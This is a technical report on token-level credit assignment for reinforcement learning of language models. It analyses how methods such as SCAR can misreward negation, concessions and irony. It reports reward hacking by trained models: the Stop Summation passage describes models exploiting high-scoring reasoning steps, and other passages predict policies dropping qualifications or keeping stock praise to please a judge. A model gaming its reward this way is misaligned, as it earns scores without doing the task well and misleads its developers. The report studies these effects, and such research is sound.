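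SCAR approximates the Shapley values with Owen values to avoid scoring all 2ⁿ versions. It arranges the parts in nested groups and, while varying the parts of one group, keeps or masks each of the other groups as a whole. The number of calls then grows with the square of the number of parts. The approximation changes how joint effects are divided. In the sentence about wooden acting and a gripping story, an effect of 0.8 appeared only when "although", the complaint and the praise were all present, and the Shapley value gave each of them 0.27. If "although" and the complaint form one group and the praise another, the Owen value splits the effect equally between the groups, so the praise gets 0.4 and the other two get 0.2 each.

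Cao and colleagues tested the method with PPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews so that they are positive, summarising Reddit posts, and following instructions. The table shows the average reward on the test prompts.

| Task | One final reward | Equal share for every token | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

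Dividing the score equally ignores which tokens mattered, yet on film reviews it produced more than a third of SCAR's improvement. Part of the benefit there therefore came from earlier rewards. On the other two tasks, equal division helped very little or did harm, so SCAR's improvement on those tasks must come from how it divides the score.

These rewards come from the same judge that supplied the training signal, and a policy can learn to score well with one judge without writing better. The difference was smaller with two outside judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. The policies were also small, ranging from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter model.

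Phrases were a much better unit than tokens. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards rose to similar levels, though Cao and colleagues had the compute for only one run of each. The token version earned less reward per GPU hour than attention-based credit.

### Gradients of a verdict

Gradients are a much cheaper way to get a number for every token than scoring masked versions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply gradient times embedding to a judge that answers questions about a text. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient when to see a doctor. The judge reads the answer and one criterion, and writes "True" or "False". If it writes "True", each token of the answer gets the score

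bₜ = eₜ · ∂ log p(True) / ∂eₜ

where eₜ is the token's embedding. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

aₜ = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σ exp(bₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares favour the highest scores. Each token's reward is the sum, over all criteria, of its share times the criterion's weight, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and τ is 1. Their shares of the reward are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the third token earns 9% even though it made the judge less likely to output "True". Only criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, produce penalties. A criterion that the answer fails to meet adds nothing to any token's reward, so the method does not show where the answer went wrong.

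The rewards are summed into future returns, which GRPO then averages over all tokens of all answers in the group. This favours early tokens. If every answer has four tokens with rewards of 0.25 each, the future returns are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625. The last two tokens of every answer therefore have negative advantages, even though the judge scored all the answers equally. Ordinary GRPO would leave the policy unchanged here.

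The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the policy did not learn from a stronger model. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria, training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 32.2 to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO. Across two medical datasets, the method reached GRPO's level in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps. Replacing the judge with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9. A stronger model did the final grading, and a second grader gave the same ranking on HealthBench.

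Another experiment ignored the direction of the gradients and divided the reward among tokens according to the size of each token's gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this also beats ordinary GRPO. However, the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the scores of the untrained model. In their main results, GRPO scored 39.5 on HealthBench, while the two variants that ignored direction scored 38.7 and 38.0. Both variants also did worse than GRPO on one of the other three datasets. Dense rewards alone were therefore no improvement, and the method of computing each token's share mattered.

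For mathematical reasoning, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a solution. Their method, Process-to-Token or P2T, asks how much a step's score would change if a "null" token replaced one of its tokens, and estimates the answer from the gradient:

Iᵢ ≈ (eᵢ − e_null) · ∂R/∂eᵢ

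Here R is the step's score. The token's reward is

rᵢ = R + η × wᵢ × R, with wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ |Iⱼ|

where the sum runs over the tokens in the step and η is normally 0.5. Take a step with a score of 0.8 and three tokens with influences of 3, −2 and 1. The weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the rewards are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.87. The second token lowered the score and gets the second-largest reward, because the formula uses only the size of the influence (a version that kept the sign did slightly worse). In a step with a negative score, all three tokens would get penalties. P2T adds these rewards directly to GRPO's advantages and does not sum them over later tokens.

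On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 28.8% with ordinary GRPO and 40.3% with GRPO and P2T, a difference of three to four problems. Its average over seven maths benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Some of that gain came from having a second judge, because giving every token its step's score without dividing it further raised the average to 50.6%. Dividing the score within steps accounts for the remaining 3.2 points.

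That is a lot for a small adjustment. The weights in a step sum to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token's reward rises by only 0.5%. The adjustment can matter only if a few tokens have most of the influence. For example, a token with a fifth of the influence would gain 10%.

The results also depended on the null token, as masking results usually do. The reward model's padding token gave 53.8%, an all-zero embedding gave 51.4%, and the end-of-reply token gave 50.3%. The end-of-reply token did worse than not dividing the step scores at all. Grad2Reward uses the all-zero embedding as its reference point. Changing the process reward model made a similar difference, with averages from 50.0% to 53.8%.

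Neither gradient method uses second derivatives, but interactions still affect their results. For the smooth version of "not good" used earlier, f = g − 0.2n − 1.8gn, the slopes at the full phrase are −0.8 for "good" and −2 for "not". These equal the leave-one-out values, which count the interaction of −1.8 twice.

### Masking the reasoning or the instructions

The policy can also serve as its own judge. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) measure how much a policy's final answer depends on each part of its reasoning. They find up to ten spans per solution by searching for calculations and sentence boundaries, then replace one span at a time with padding tokens and record how much the log-probability of the final answer falls. Within each solution, they convert these drops into weights from 0.5 for the least important span to 4 for the most important. Tokens outside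 the spans get a weight of 1, and the final answer gets 1.5.

The method multiplies each token's advantage by a positive weight, which changes the size of an update but never its direction. In a correct solution, training therefore reinforces even the spans that made the final answer less likely (3.5% of spans), though less strongly. The method measures support for whatever answer the policy gave, so in a wrong solution the calculation that led to the wrong answer gets the heaviest penalty.

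On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, three models with up to 3 billion parameters scored 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher with this method than with equal weights. With three runs per setting, the difference at the end of training was statistically significant for only one model. In control experiments that strengthen the case, the researchers reversed the weights so that important spans counted least, and all three models scored 0.3 to 1.8 points lower than with equal weights. The extra scoring lengthened training by 32% to 74%. The method did not improve results on programming tasks, which Khandoga and colleagues attribute partly to their search patterns and partly to the fact that many parts of a program have to be right at once.

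Masking one span at a time is leave-one-out, and it has trouble with repetition here too. In one problem, a guest who avoids mango can eat 28 of the 36 dishes at a buffet. The span that works out how many dishes contain fresh mango got an importance of 806, the highest in the solution. The final calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, got only 102, the lowest. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the next sentence repeats that the guest can eat 28 dishes, so masking the calculation leaves the answer visible. Masking the calculation and that sentence together would show which explanation is right.

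*CoRT*, from July 2026, removes part of the prompt instead of part of the answer. CoRT stands for Counterfactual Replay for Token-Level Rubric-Guided Policy Optimization. After the policy has written an answer to a prompt that includes a rubric, the method computes the probability of each token in that answer twice, once with the criteria in the prompt and once without them. The signal is

log π(yₜ with the criteria) − log π(yₜ without them)

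Suppose one criterion asks for a bulleted list. A bullet might have a probability of 0.9 with the criteria and 0.3 without them, a difference of 1.1 in log-probability, while "the" is equally likely in both cases. Only the bullet, then, seems to depend on the criteria. CoRT turns these differences into token weights within fixed limits and multiplies the answer's GRPO advantage by each token's weight. This requires one more scoring pass but no further text generation. CoRT outperformed ordinary GRPO by an average of 4.4 percentage points on instruction-following benchmarks.

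A token can depend heavily on the rubric without helping to meet it. If the policy follows an instruction incorrectly, the tokens of that attempt may depend on the rubric more than any others. CoRT then gives them a large share of the penalty, which is reasonable, but it also gives a large penalty to a token that met one criterion in an answer that failed the others. *CriPO* (2026) corrects the advantages of such tokens. The tokens it identifies include facts, numbers and logical connectives, which link statements.

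Results on maths problems give another reason for caution. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* compares token probabilities with and without information about the outcome. The largest shifts often fell on wording that could easily have been different, and they did not reliably show whether a token's probability should be raised or lowered. The method therefore gives less credit to the tokens whose probabilities shift most, the opposite of CoRT's approach, and it also outperformed GRPO. The two results may be compatible. Surface wording rarely earns the reward in a maths solution, but it can under a rubric, since rubrics often require a particular form, such as a bulleted list.

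Related methods get the signal from a different source or apply it differently. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to judge which tokens are relevant to each criterion. *Using Experience Twice* (November 2026) also replays each response with and without a rubric, but for agents that act over many turns. The policy writes the rubrics itself, and the method adds a correction to each token's advantage instead of multiplying it. Unlike a positive weight, a large enough correction can reverse the advantage's sign.

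### From written critiques to span rewards

A critic who explains what is wrong with a text often points to the place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, turn such criticism into rewards. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique and then quotes the good and poor spans that the critique supports. The researchers train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the same kind of critique and lists. During training of the policy, this model reads each answer, and every token gets

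- +1 if it is in a good span
- −1 if it is in a poor span
- 0 otherwise

PPO then adds up these rewards over later tokens, discounting more distant ones. The rewards don't have to sum to any overall score, and a good span of ten tokens receives ten times the total reward of a good span of one.

The critic reads the whole answer before labelling any of it, so it could in principle mark "not good" as a single span, or treat a conceded complaint as harmless. But it can only label words that are in the answer, so it can't directly mark an omission. In one example, the critic faults a summary for leaving out the writer's worry about rejection, but marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor spans, though neither phrase causes the omission.

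The trained critic often disagrees with GPT-4o about which tokens to mark as poor. On programs, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens the critic marked, and the critic found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o marked. On general questions, the figures were 46% and 22%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a poor token matters less than marking a token wrongly, because a missed token gets no reward, while a wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

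Even so, the method did better than PPO with a single reward on all three tasks. Its summaries scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary, compared with 0.262 for PPO. It solved an average of 66.1% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.5%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, was 34.7%, compared with 32.4%. Worse labels weakened the results and could make dividing the reward worse than using a single one. When GPT-4o labelled spans without reasoning first, the summaries still beat PPO's, scoring 0.275, but the average on programming problems fell to 59.2%, below the 61.1% of the model before this training. Labelling about 70% of all tokens, many of them function words, lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196.

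### Signs and interaction terms

Only SCAR and Text2Grad can use the same judgment to reward one part of a sentence and penalise another. In the other methods, all the credit from one judgment has the same sign and varies only in size from token to token. Six of the seven methods have no separate term for the joint effect of two parts, and the abstract of *CoRT*, the seventh, describes none. The table shows the sign of the credit before the training algorithm subtracts any average or prediction.

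| Method | Unit | Source of credit | Sign | Interaction terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based credit | Token | Attention in the reward model's last layer | Same as the score | None |
| SCAR | Token, phrase or sentence | Reward model's scores on masked answers | Positive or negative | None; the shares absorb joint effects |
| Grad2Reward | Token | Gradient of the judge's verdict | Same as the criterion's weight | None |
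| P2T | Token within a step | Gradient of the step's score | Same as the step's score | None |
| Counterfactual span masking | Span of reasoning | Drop in the final answer's probability | Same as the answer's advantage | None; masks one span at a time |
| CoRT | Token | Change in the token's probability without the criteria | Same as the answer's advantage | None in the abstract |
| Text2Grad | Span | Written critique | Positive, negative or zero | None; the critic sees the whole answer |

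## What training reinforces when a span is wrongly credited

SCAR can penalise part of a text even when the whole text scores well. Cao and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins with a concession. The prompt was "While some scenes were", and the policy continued with "initially disturbing to sit through", then praised the scenes in the main clause for "a deeply powerful and moving story". The figure prints seventeen numbers, which match the tokens one to one if "through" and the comma after it count as one token. On that reading, "disturbing" gets −0.5, "to" −0.1, "sit" −1.8 and "through" −0.8, while the largest positive credits are 4.0 for "moving" and 2.2 for "powerful". The conceded words get −2.4 in total, including 0.8 for "initially", and the rest of the review gets 12.0, for a sum of 9.6. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*,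 reprints the example with a total reward of 10.0, and rounding could account for the difference.

Cao and colleagues present the negative credit as an advantage over attention-based credit, which cannot go below zero in a review that scores well. But a negative Shapley value does not show that the review would have scored higher without the concession. The value is an average that includes versions with the main clause blanked out, leaving only the complaint. Scoring the same review with a different opening would settle the question, but the figure does not include that comparison.

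Also, PPO updates each token using future returns, not the printed numbers. With α = 0.8, the setting for this task, "disturbing" has a future return of about 9, because all the later praise counts towards it, and "they", the first word of the main clause, has one of about 11.5. Both figures leave out a penalty for drifting from the original model. PPO compares each return with the one predicted at that point, so training does not necessarily discourage the concession. The problem is that a token's future return leaves out the credit of the tokens before it.

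### What SCAR's theorem guarantees

The theorem in Cao and colleagues' paper states that a policy is optimal for SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal for the original single reward. The proof appeals to potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which here means every prefix. Each token then earns the extra reward

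Fₜ = Φ(prefix including yₜ) − Φ(prefix before yₜ)

When we add up these extra rewards from token t to the end, everything cancels except the first and last terms. If Φ is zero for every finished text, the sum is −Φ(prefix before yₜ). This sum is the same for every choice of yₜ, so it cannot change which choice looks best.

The proof sets out to show that SCAR's extra rewards have this form, but what it shows is that they sum to zero over every complete text. This is true, because Shapley values sum to the text's score. Every policy therefore has the same expected total reward under both schemes, and the theorem follows from that alone. A potential never appears in the proof. From token t onwards, SCAR's extra rewards sum to

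−α × (φ₁ + … + φₜ₋₁)

This equals −Φ(prefix) only if the credit of the earlier tokens is fixed before the next token is written. In the running example, "not" gets −1.1 if the next word is "good" and 0.65 if it is "bad", and no function of the prefix alone can return both values.

Training on future returns assumes that a token cannot affect earlier rewards. When that holds, dropping the earlier rewards removes noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Under SCAR, each new token changes the credit of the tokens before it, but the update for that token leaves out that change. So although SCAR has the right objective, its updates do not in general follow the gradient of that objective. Giving every token the sum of all the rewards would correct this, but because the Shapley values add up to the original score, every token would then receive that score, and the method would be ordinary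 training with one final reward.

Published papers already make parts of this objection. *RUDDER* (2018) calls a redistribution of reward "non-causal" if it depends on future actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that shaped and unshaped rewards produce equivalent updates under every learning rule. Neither paper analyzes what happens to a negated phrase.

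The objection also applies to attention-based credit, because the reward model's attention weights depend on the finished text too. Cao and colleagues cite the same guarantee for this method.

### The bias after "not"

Below, we derive how large the error can be from the scores this report uses throughout for "not good" and "not bad". The scores are invented, not experimental results.

Suppose the policy has already written "not" and the next word will end the review. It can choose "good", "bad" or a neutral word such as "long". A neutral word scores 0 alone and leaves the score of "not" at −0.2, so its Shapley value is 0. The future return of the second word is

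α × φ + (1 − α) × v(N)

where φ is that word's Shapley value and v(N) is the score of the whole phrase.

| Second word | Score of the phrase | Future return, α = 0.8 | Future return, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| "long" | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
| "good" | −1 | −0.12 | 0.1 |

With α = 1, the order is exactly reversed. Compared with the neutral word "long", writing "good" lowers the judge's score by 0.8 but raises the future return by 0.1. Writing "bad" raises the score by 0.7 but lowers the future return by 0.15. The difference between the two changes is in the credit of "not", which falls by 0.9 when "good" follows and rises by 0.85 when "bad" follows.

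With α = 0.8, the order is correct but the differences are tiny. The advantage of "bad" over "good" shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1. Relative to the neutral word, the sign reverses for "bad" when α exceeds about 0.82 and for "good" when it exceeds about 0.89. Cao and colleagues used α = 0.8 for film reviews and instructions, and α = 1 for summaries.

A short formula shows when this happens. In a text of two parts, let *a* be the second part's effect on the score when it stands alone, and *c* its effect when it follows the first part. Compared with a neutral alternative, the second part changes the future return by

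(1 − α/2) × c + (α/2) × a

Only *c* matters for the choice the policy faces, but *a* has up to half the weight. If the two have opposite signs and *a* is large enough, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. For "good", *a* is 1 and *c* is −0.8.

With α = 1, the sign is wrong whenever a word's effect reverses in context and is weaker there than alone. Negation often works like that, since people tend to rate "not good" as less negative than "bad". Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings give a rough idea of how many words this affects. If a judge lowered every positive word by 0.926, the average drop they found, and scored "not" alone at 0, the signal would have the wrong sign for positive words rated between 0.46 and 0.93. With α = 0.8, which keeps a fifth of the final reward, the range would still be 0.56 to 0.93.

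SCAR also gets negation right in some cases. If "not" is in the prompt, it is present in every masked version, so "good" is credited only with its effect in that context. If a parser keeps "not good" as one phrase, SCAR assigns the full −1 to the last token of the phrase, and both words have the correct future return. The problem then occurs between clauses or sentences that change each other's effect.

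### Concession, irony and conditionals

The earlier examples of these constructions also have two parts, so the same formula applies to them. In the table, the real effect and the training signal are both relative to a neutral second part.

| Written first | Written second | Real effect | Signal, α = 0.8 | Signal, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The story is gripping" | "although the acting is wooden" | −0.2 | −0.52 | −0.6 |
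| Sprained ankle | Ironic praise | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "If the air pressure is a third of normal" | Water boils at about 70 °C | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Water boils at about 70 °C | "if the air pressure is a third of normal" | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |

A concession at the end of a sentence lowers the score only slightly in context, but its penalty is two and a half to three times too large. If the judge scored balanced reviews higher, the error could turn a reward into a penalty. Suppose the first clause scored 1 and admitting the wooden acting raised the score to 1.2. The admission would still score −1 alone, and training would penalise it whenever α exceeded one third. A policy trained this way would learn to leave out qualifications that raise the judge's score.

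The error is smaller when the concession comes first, as in Cao and colleagues' figure. The praise that follows "although the acting is wooden" raises the score by 1.8, but with α = 1 its signal is 1.4, so training still favours it, but less than it should. The formula therefore predicts that trailing qualifications should disappear sooner than leading ones.

Irony produces the opposite mistake. Cheerful words after bad news lower the score by 1, but with α = 1 they receive no penalty. If the irony were slightly weaker and the words lowered the score by only 0.8, they would receive a small reward. Training is therefore likely to preserve stock praise even where it spoils the text. The risk is greater when the reward model gives praise a high score in isolation, because *a* is then larger. The study of single tokens as answers found this preference for positive words in most of the reward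 models it examined.

For conditionals, the reward depends on whether the condition comes before or after the claim. A condition added after a claim earns a clear reward, but only half to three fifths of what it should. A true consequence written after its condition earns little or nothing. If the judge penalized the claim alone more than it rewarded the full sentence, training would discourage the policy from finishing the sentence correctly.

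Cue words such as "not", "although" and "if" can get large shares of the credit, which could also lead training to overuse them. Under SCAR, a large share does not have this effect for a cue word that opens the text, because the word's future return includes all the later credit and equals the full score, whatever its own share. The risk is greater with methods that update each token using only its own share. A word like "but" may strongly influence many high-scoring texts, and such a method would then strengthen it more than the words around it, even if another connective would have worked as well.

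### Credit that cannot change sign

Most of the methods in the previous section give all the credit from one judgment the same sign, but their weights can still favour the wrong word. Suppose two answers share a prefix and then differ in one word, and their advantages are 1.5 and 0.5. If the word in the better answer has a weight of 0.5 and the word in the other has a weight of 2, their updates are 0.75 and 1, so training reinforces the worse word more. These numbers are invented, but Khandoga and colleagues' weights run from 0.5 to 4. Such errors may cancel out over many samples, unless the weights are consistently larger for one of the words.

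Turning positive shares into rewards and summing them over later tokens is riskier, because credit assigned to earlier tokens is again dropped. Suppose attention-based credit spreads each text's whole score over its tokens, and "not good" scores −1 while "not long" scores −0.2. If "good" gets 10% of the attention in its text and "long" gets 90% in its own, their future returns are −0.1 and −0.18. Training then prefers "good", even though "not good" has the lower score and every token's credit has the same sign as its text's score.

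Wu and colleagues found that signed credit worked less well than their usual method, which ignores the direction of a token's influence. The signed version adds to the reward of tokens that raised the step's score and subtracts from the reward of tokens that lowered it. It averaged 52.6% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for the usual method and 50.6% when every token got its step's score. They suggest that the positive and negative adjustments within a step do not balance, and leave a better use of the sign to future work.

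That result is limited evidence about penalties, because the comparison did not test a method that can turn the reward for part of a good step negative. In the signed version, each token starts with the full step score R, and the adjustment is at most half of R. For the earlier example step, with a score of 0.8 and influences of 3, −2 and 1, the signed rewards are 1.00, 0.67 and 0.87, so the second token gets less than the others but no penalty. The comparison shows that adjusting rewards by sign was less useful than adjusting them by size alone, on mathematical reasoning, with influences estimated from a gradient.

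Cao and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. SCAR, which can give negative credit to parts of a good text, beat attention-based credit in 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on instructions. But SCAR also measures influence differently, so negative credit may not be the reason it did better. Neither study shows whether negative credit helps or hurts when one part of a sentence reverses another.

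### What training has reinforced in practice

Researchers have directly observed that giving every token the same credit also reinforces mistakes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in solutions with positive advantages during the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At each checkpoint they examined, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens lay inside a marked error, and GRPO made all of them more likely, along with the valid steps around them.

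One solution to a geometry problem reached the correct answer after broken formulas, an unneeded table, stray Korean text and the phrase "You're absolutely right". Its advantage was 2.65, the value GRPO assigns to the only correct answer in a group of eight. The stray text therefore received one of the strongest boosts possible in that setup.

Lou and colleagues reduce the positive credit of risky tokens, meaning those that were much less likely than the policy's typical choice at that point. Even the riskiest tokens keep at least a tenth of their credit. Across eight maths and science benchmarks, this raised the average score by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO for four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate test on the smallest model, the targeted reduction gave 31.7%, compared with 27.0% for reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens to the same extent and 29.1% for removing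 the risky tokens' credit entirely.

This evidence concerns uniform credit on maths problems and a different kind of error from the ones derived above. The method identifies words that are improbable in context. A stock compliment is usually very probable, and so is the "good" in "not good", so neither would lose credit. If anything, the method would be worse at detecting an error that training has already made common.

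In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues trained models with a process reward model and found that adding up future step rewards leads the trained models to exploit steps with high rewards. They regard this summation as the main cause of reward hacking in such training. A model can earn more reward by writing more of the kinds of steps that score well, whether or not they help solve the problem.

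Shapley credit has some protection against this, because the shares always sum to the score of the whole text. Adding another compliment increases the total only if the judge scores the longer text higher. But the future return at a particular word can still rise while the total falls, as it does for "good" after "not". Methods that add token rewards on top of the final reward, such as Wu and colleagues' method, don't have even this constraint on the total.

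None of this tests the predictions about lost concessions or misplaced praise. Cao et al., Wu et al. and Lou et al. report no separate results for texts with negation, concession, irony or conditionals. A suitable experiment would train the same policy twice, once with a single final reward and once with divided credit, using a judge known to handle these constructions. It would then count how often each trained policy writes a trailing concession when the judge scores the text higher with one, and check whether the policy picks "good" or "bad" after "not". It would need several values of α, since the predicted errors grow with α.

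### Reasons to expect less damage

Training can improve results on average even when it wrongly credits a minority of phrases, because most words in a favourable review do roughly what they would do alone. SCAR earned more reward than ordinary training on all three of its tasks, and outside judges preferred its summaries and answers more often than not. *SSVPO* (Li et al., 2026), which divides credit among the steps of a solution, reports accuracy up to 11.6% higher than that of ordinary methods, with up to 18.1% fewer tokens. SCAR's gains suggest that its updates do not regularly point the wrong way, but average gains are little evidence about the phrases whose words act differently together than alone.

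Such gains can also depend on whether methods are compared at equal updates, tokens or GPU time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,668 training runs to test adding dense rewards to GRPO and changing the choice of training prompts. Their main dense reward sampled continuations from points within a maths solution and scored each segment by the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. With equal numbers of generated tokens, it was 14.3 points behind, because the continuations took up 91% of its tokens. With equal GPU time, it was 7.8 points behind. SCAR's extra computation comes from scoring masked texts instead of generating new ones. When Cao and colleagues compared methods by GPU hours,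 phrase-level credit led to higher reward than the alternatives, though they ran each method only once.

Singh and colleagues also found that credit can lower accuracy even when it points in the right direction. In a separate setup, they added the same kind of reward to GRPO's advantages with a high weight, and final accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. Throughout training, the part of the update that ordinary GRPO could not have produced stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the best direction. They think the policy over-optimised the reward. A bad outcome from divided credit therefore does not prove that the credit had the wrong sign, and an experiment on negation would have to distinguish a reversed sign from over-optimisation.

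Most methods also keep some reward for the whole text. Wu and colleagues keep both the final result and the step's score, and explain that the step's score limits the damage from noisy attributions. SCAR kept a fifth of the final reward in two of its three tasks. That is just enough to restore the correct order of "not good" and "not bad", but the differences are so small that ordinary training noise could outweigh them. A fifth would not be enough for a word that scores 0.7 alone and −0.226 after a negation, where the sign reverses once α exceeds 0.49.

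The penalty for drifting from the original model is another safeguard, because a policy that repeats stock phrases will usually drift. On film reviews, Cao and colleagues report that SCAR earned more reward than ordinary training at the same distance from the original model, which they take as a sign that the gains did not come from gibberish. Fluent reviews that drop their concessions would also pass that test, since a small change in wording may be enough to remove a concession.

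Finally, a policy chooses each word based on the words before it, so raising the probability of "good" after "very" need not raise it after "not". But the policy can learn which word to choose in each context only if the signal within that context is right. Suppose a policy can either write the one-word review "long", which scores 0, or start with "not" and then choose between "good" and "bad" with even odds. The best review it can write is "not bad", which scores 0.5.

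With α = 1, the updates after "not" favour "good". As "good" becomes more likely, the average score of reviews that start with "not" falls from −0.25 towards −1. The first word's future return is the full score, so the policy correctly learns to avoid "not" and ends up writing "long". With one final reward, the updates after "not" would favour "bad" from the start, and training should eventually arrive at "not bad". The best policy is the same in both cases, as the theorem says, but with α = 1 the updates lead away from it. The finished policy's reviews then contain no negation, so the reversed phrase doesn't appear in them.

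The bias depends on how SCAR fills the gaps as well as on its use of Shapley values. Cao and colleagues note that v(S) would ideally be the expected reward when the policy rewrites the missing parts, but they use blanks because blanks are more practical. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces removed actions with new ones from a policy, and redraws later actions whenever the situation has changed. If this method replaced "not" with "very", it would also choose a new word to follow it, so "good" would get no credit for the praise it might have expressed in another sentence. Li and colleagues tested the method in small artificial environments, not on language.

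## Credit that takes context into account

SCAR could rank "good" above "bad" after "not" because part of each word's credit came from texts without "not". One remedy is to measure each word's effect only in the context the policy had already written when it chose that word.

### Prefix differences

The prefix value V is the reward expected for the finished text, given what the policy has written so far. Each token's credit is the change it makes to that value:

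cₜ = V(prefix including yₜ) − V(prefix before yₜ)

Suppose the policy's reviews score 0 on average. Suppose also that after "not" it ends the review with "bad" 8 times in 15 and with "good" the other 7. Reviews that start with "not" then average (8 × 0.5 − 7 × 1)/15 = −0.2. So "not" gets −0.2, and the next word gets 0.7 if it is "bad" or −0.8 if it is "good". The credit for the second word is correctly positive for "bad" and negative for "good", and the gap of 1.5 equals the full difference between the two reviews' scores.

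The credits add up to the final score because each intermediate prefix value is added once and subtracted once. "Not bad" gets −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and "not good" gets −0.2 − 0.8 = −1. The sum needs no separate interaction term, since the word that completes a pair receives the whole interaction. "Good" scores 1 alone and its interaction with "not" is −1.8, so its credit in "not good" is −0.8.

The credit for "not" changes as the policy learns. Once the policy follows "not" with "bad" more than two thirds of the time, reviews that start with "not" average above 0, and "not" gets positive credit. The policy can therefore reach "not bad", which it never does under SCAR with α = 1.

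A late phrase can turn earlier praise ironic. Suppose the post about the sprained ankle starts with the cheerful sentence, and the prefix values equal the judge's scores for the unfinished text. The praise then gets a credit of 1 and the injury gets −2.5, although the praise lowers the finished post's score by 1. These credits are misleading as an explanation of the post but reasonable as a training signal, because the praise was promising when the policy wrote it and only the next sentence made it ironic. If the policy often follows praise with such a sentence, the expected reward after the praise falls, and so does the credit for it.

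The harm from an error in V depends on how training uses the credits. If training adds up the credits from token t to the end, the sum is the final score minus V(prefix before yₜ). An error in that value adds noise but doesn't favour any particular word, because the value depends only on the text before yₜ. If training uses each token's own credit instead, an error in V(prefix including yₜ) can make the wrong word look best. For example, a judge might score the fragment "Although the acting is wooden" at −1, even though the policy nearly always goes on to praise the story and the finished review scores 0.8. A method that used −1 as the prefix value would penalise the opening clause unless it also counted the credit that follows.

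### Estimating prefix values

A language model can finish the same prefix many times, so the most direct way to estimate the prefix's value is to average the outcomes of fresh continuations. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this at the end of every reasoning step in a maths solution, with nine continuations each. All the tokens in a step share its credit.

They compared these estimates with those of PPO's value network, which predicts future return, using the average of 256 continuations as the reference. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the reference rose to 65% during training, while the share of estimates from nine continuations stayed between 70% and 90%. At picking the best of five sampled next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also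 grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was least like what it had been trained on.

Continuations made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion one. Both models still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in two-thirds and one-third of the time respectively, because they needed far fewer iterations. PPO, however, has to train a value network. Singh and colleagues' dense reward, which also relied on continuations, fell well behind GRPO, which takes less compute, when both had the same GPU time.

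For a ten-sentence review, if the policy wrote nine continuations from the prompt and nine from each of the nine unfinished prefixes, the judge would have 90 extra texts to score. The estimates would still be rough. In the example above, the average of nine continuations after "not" would typically be off by about 0.25. That error is large enough to hide the −0.2 for "not", but it would not hide the difference between "good" and "bad", because both are measured from the same estimate.

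Because maths problems have short answers, *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) can make the model stop reasoning and answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, so each continuation takes very little computation. Training with eight segments per solution took only 17% more resources than training with one. SHAPE adds the change in the success rate to the final reward, with a discount that penalises long segments. Its accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO's on three models, with 23% to 32% fewer tokens. A review has no short answer that the model could give early, and Ai and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

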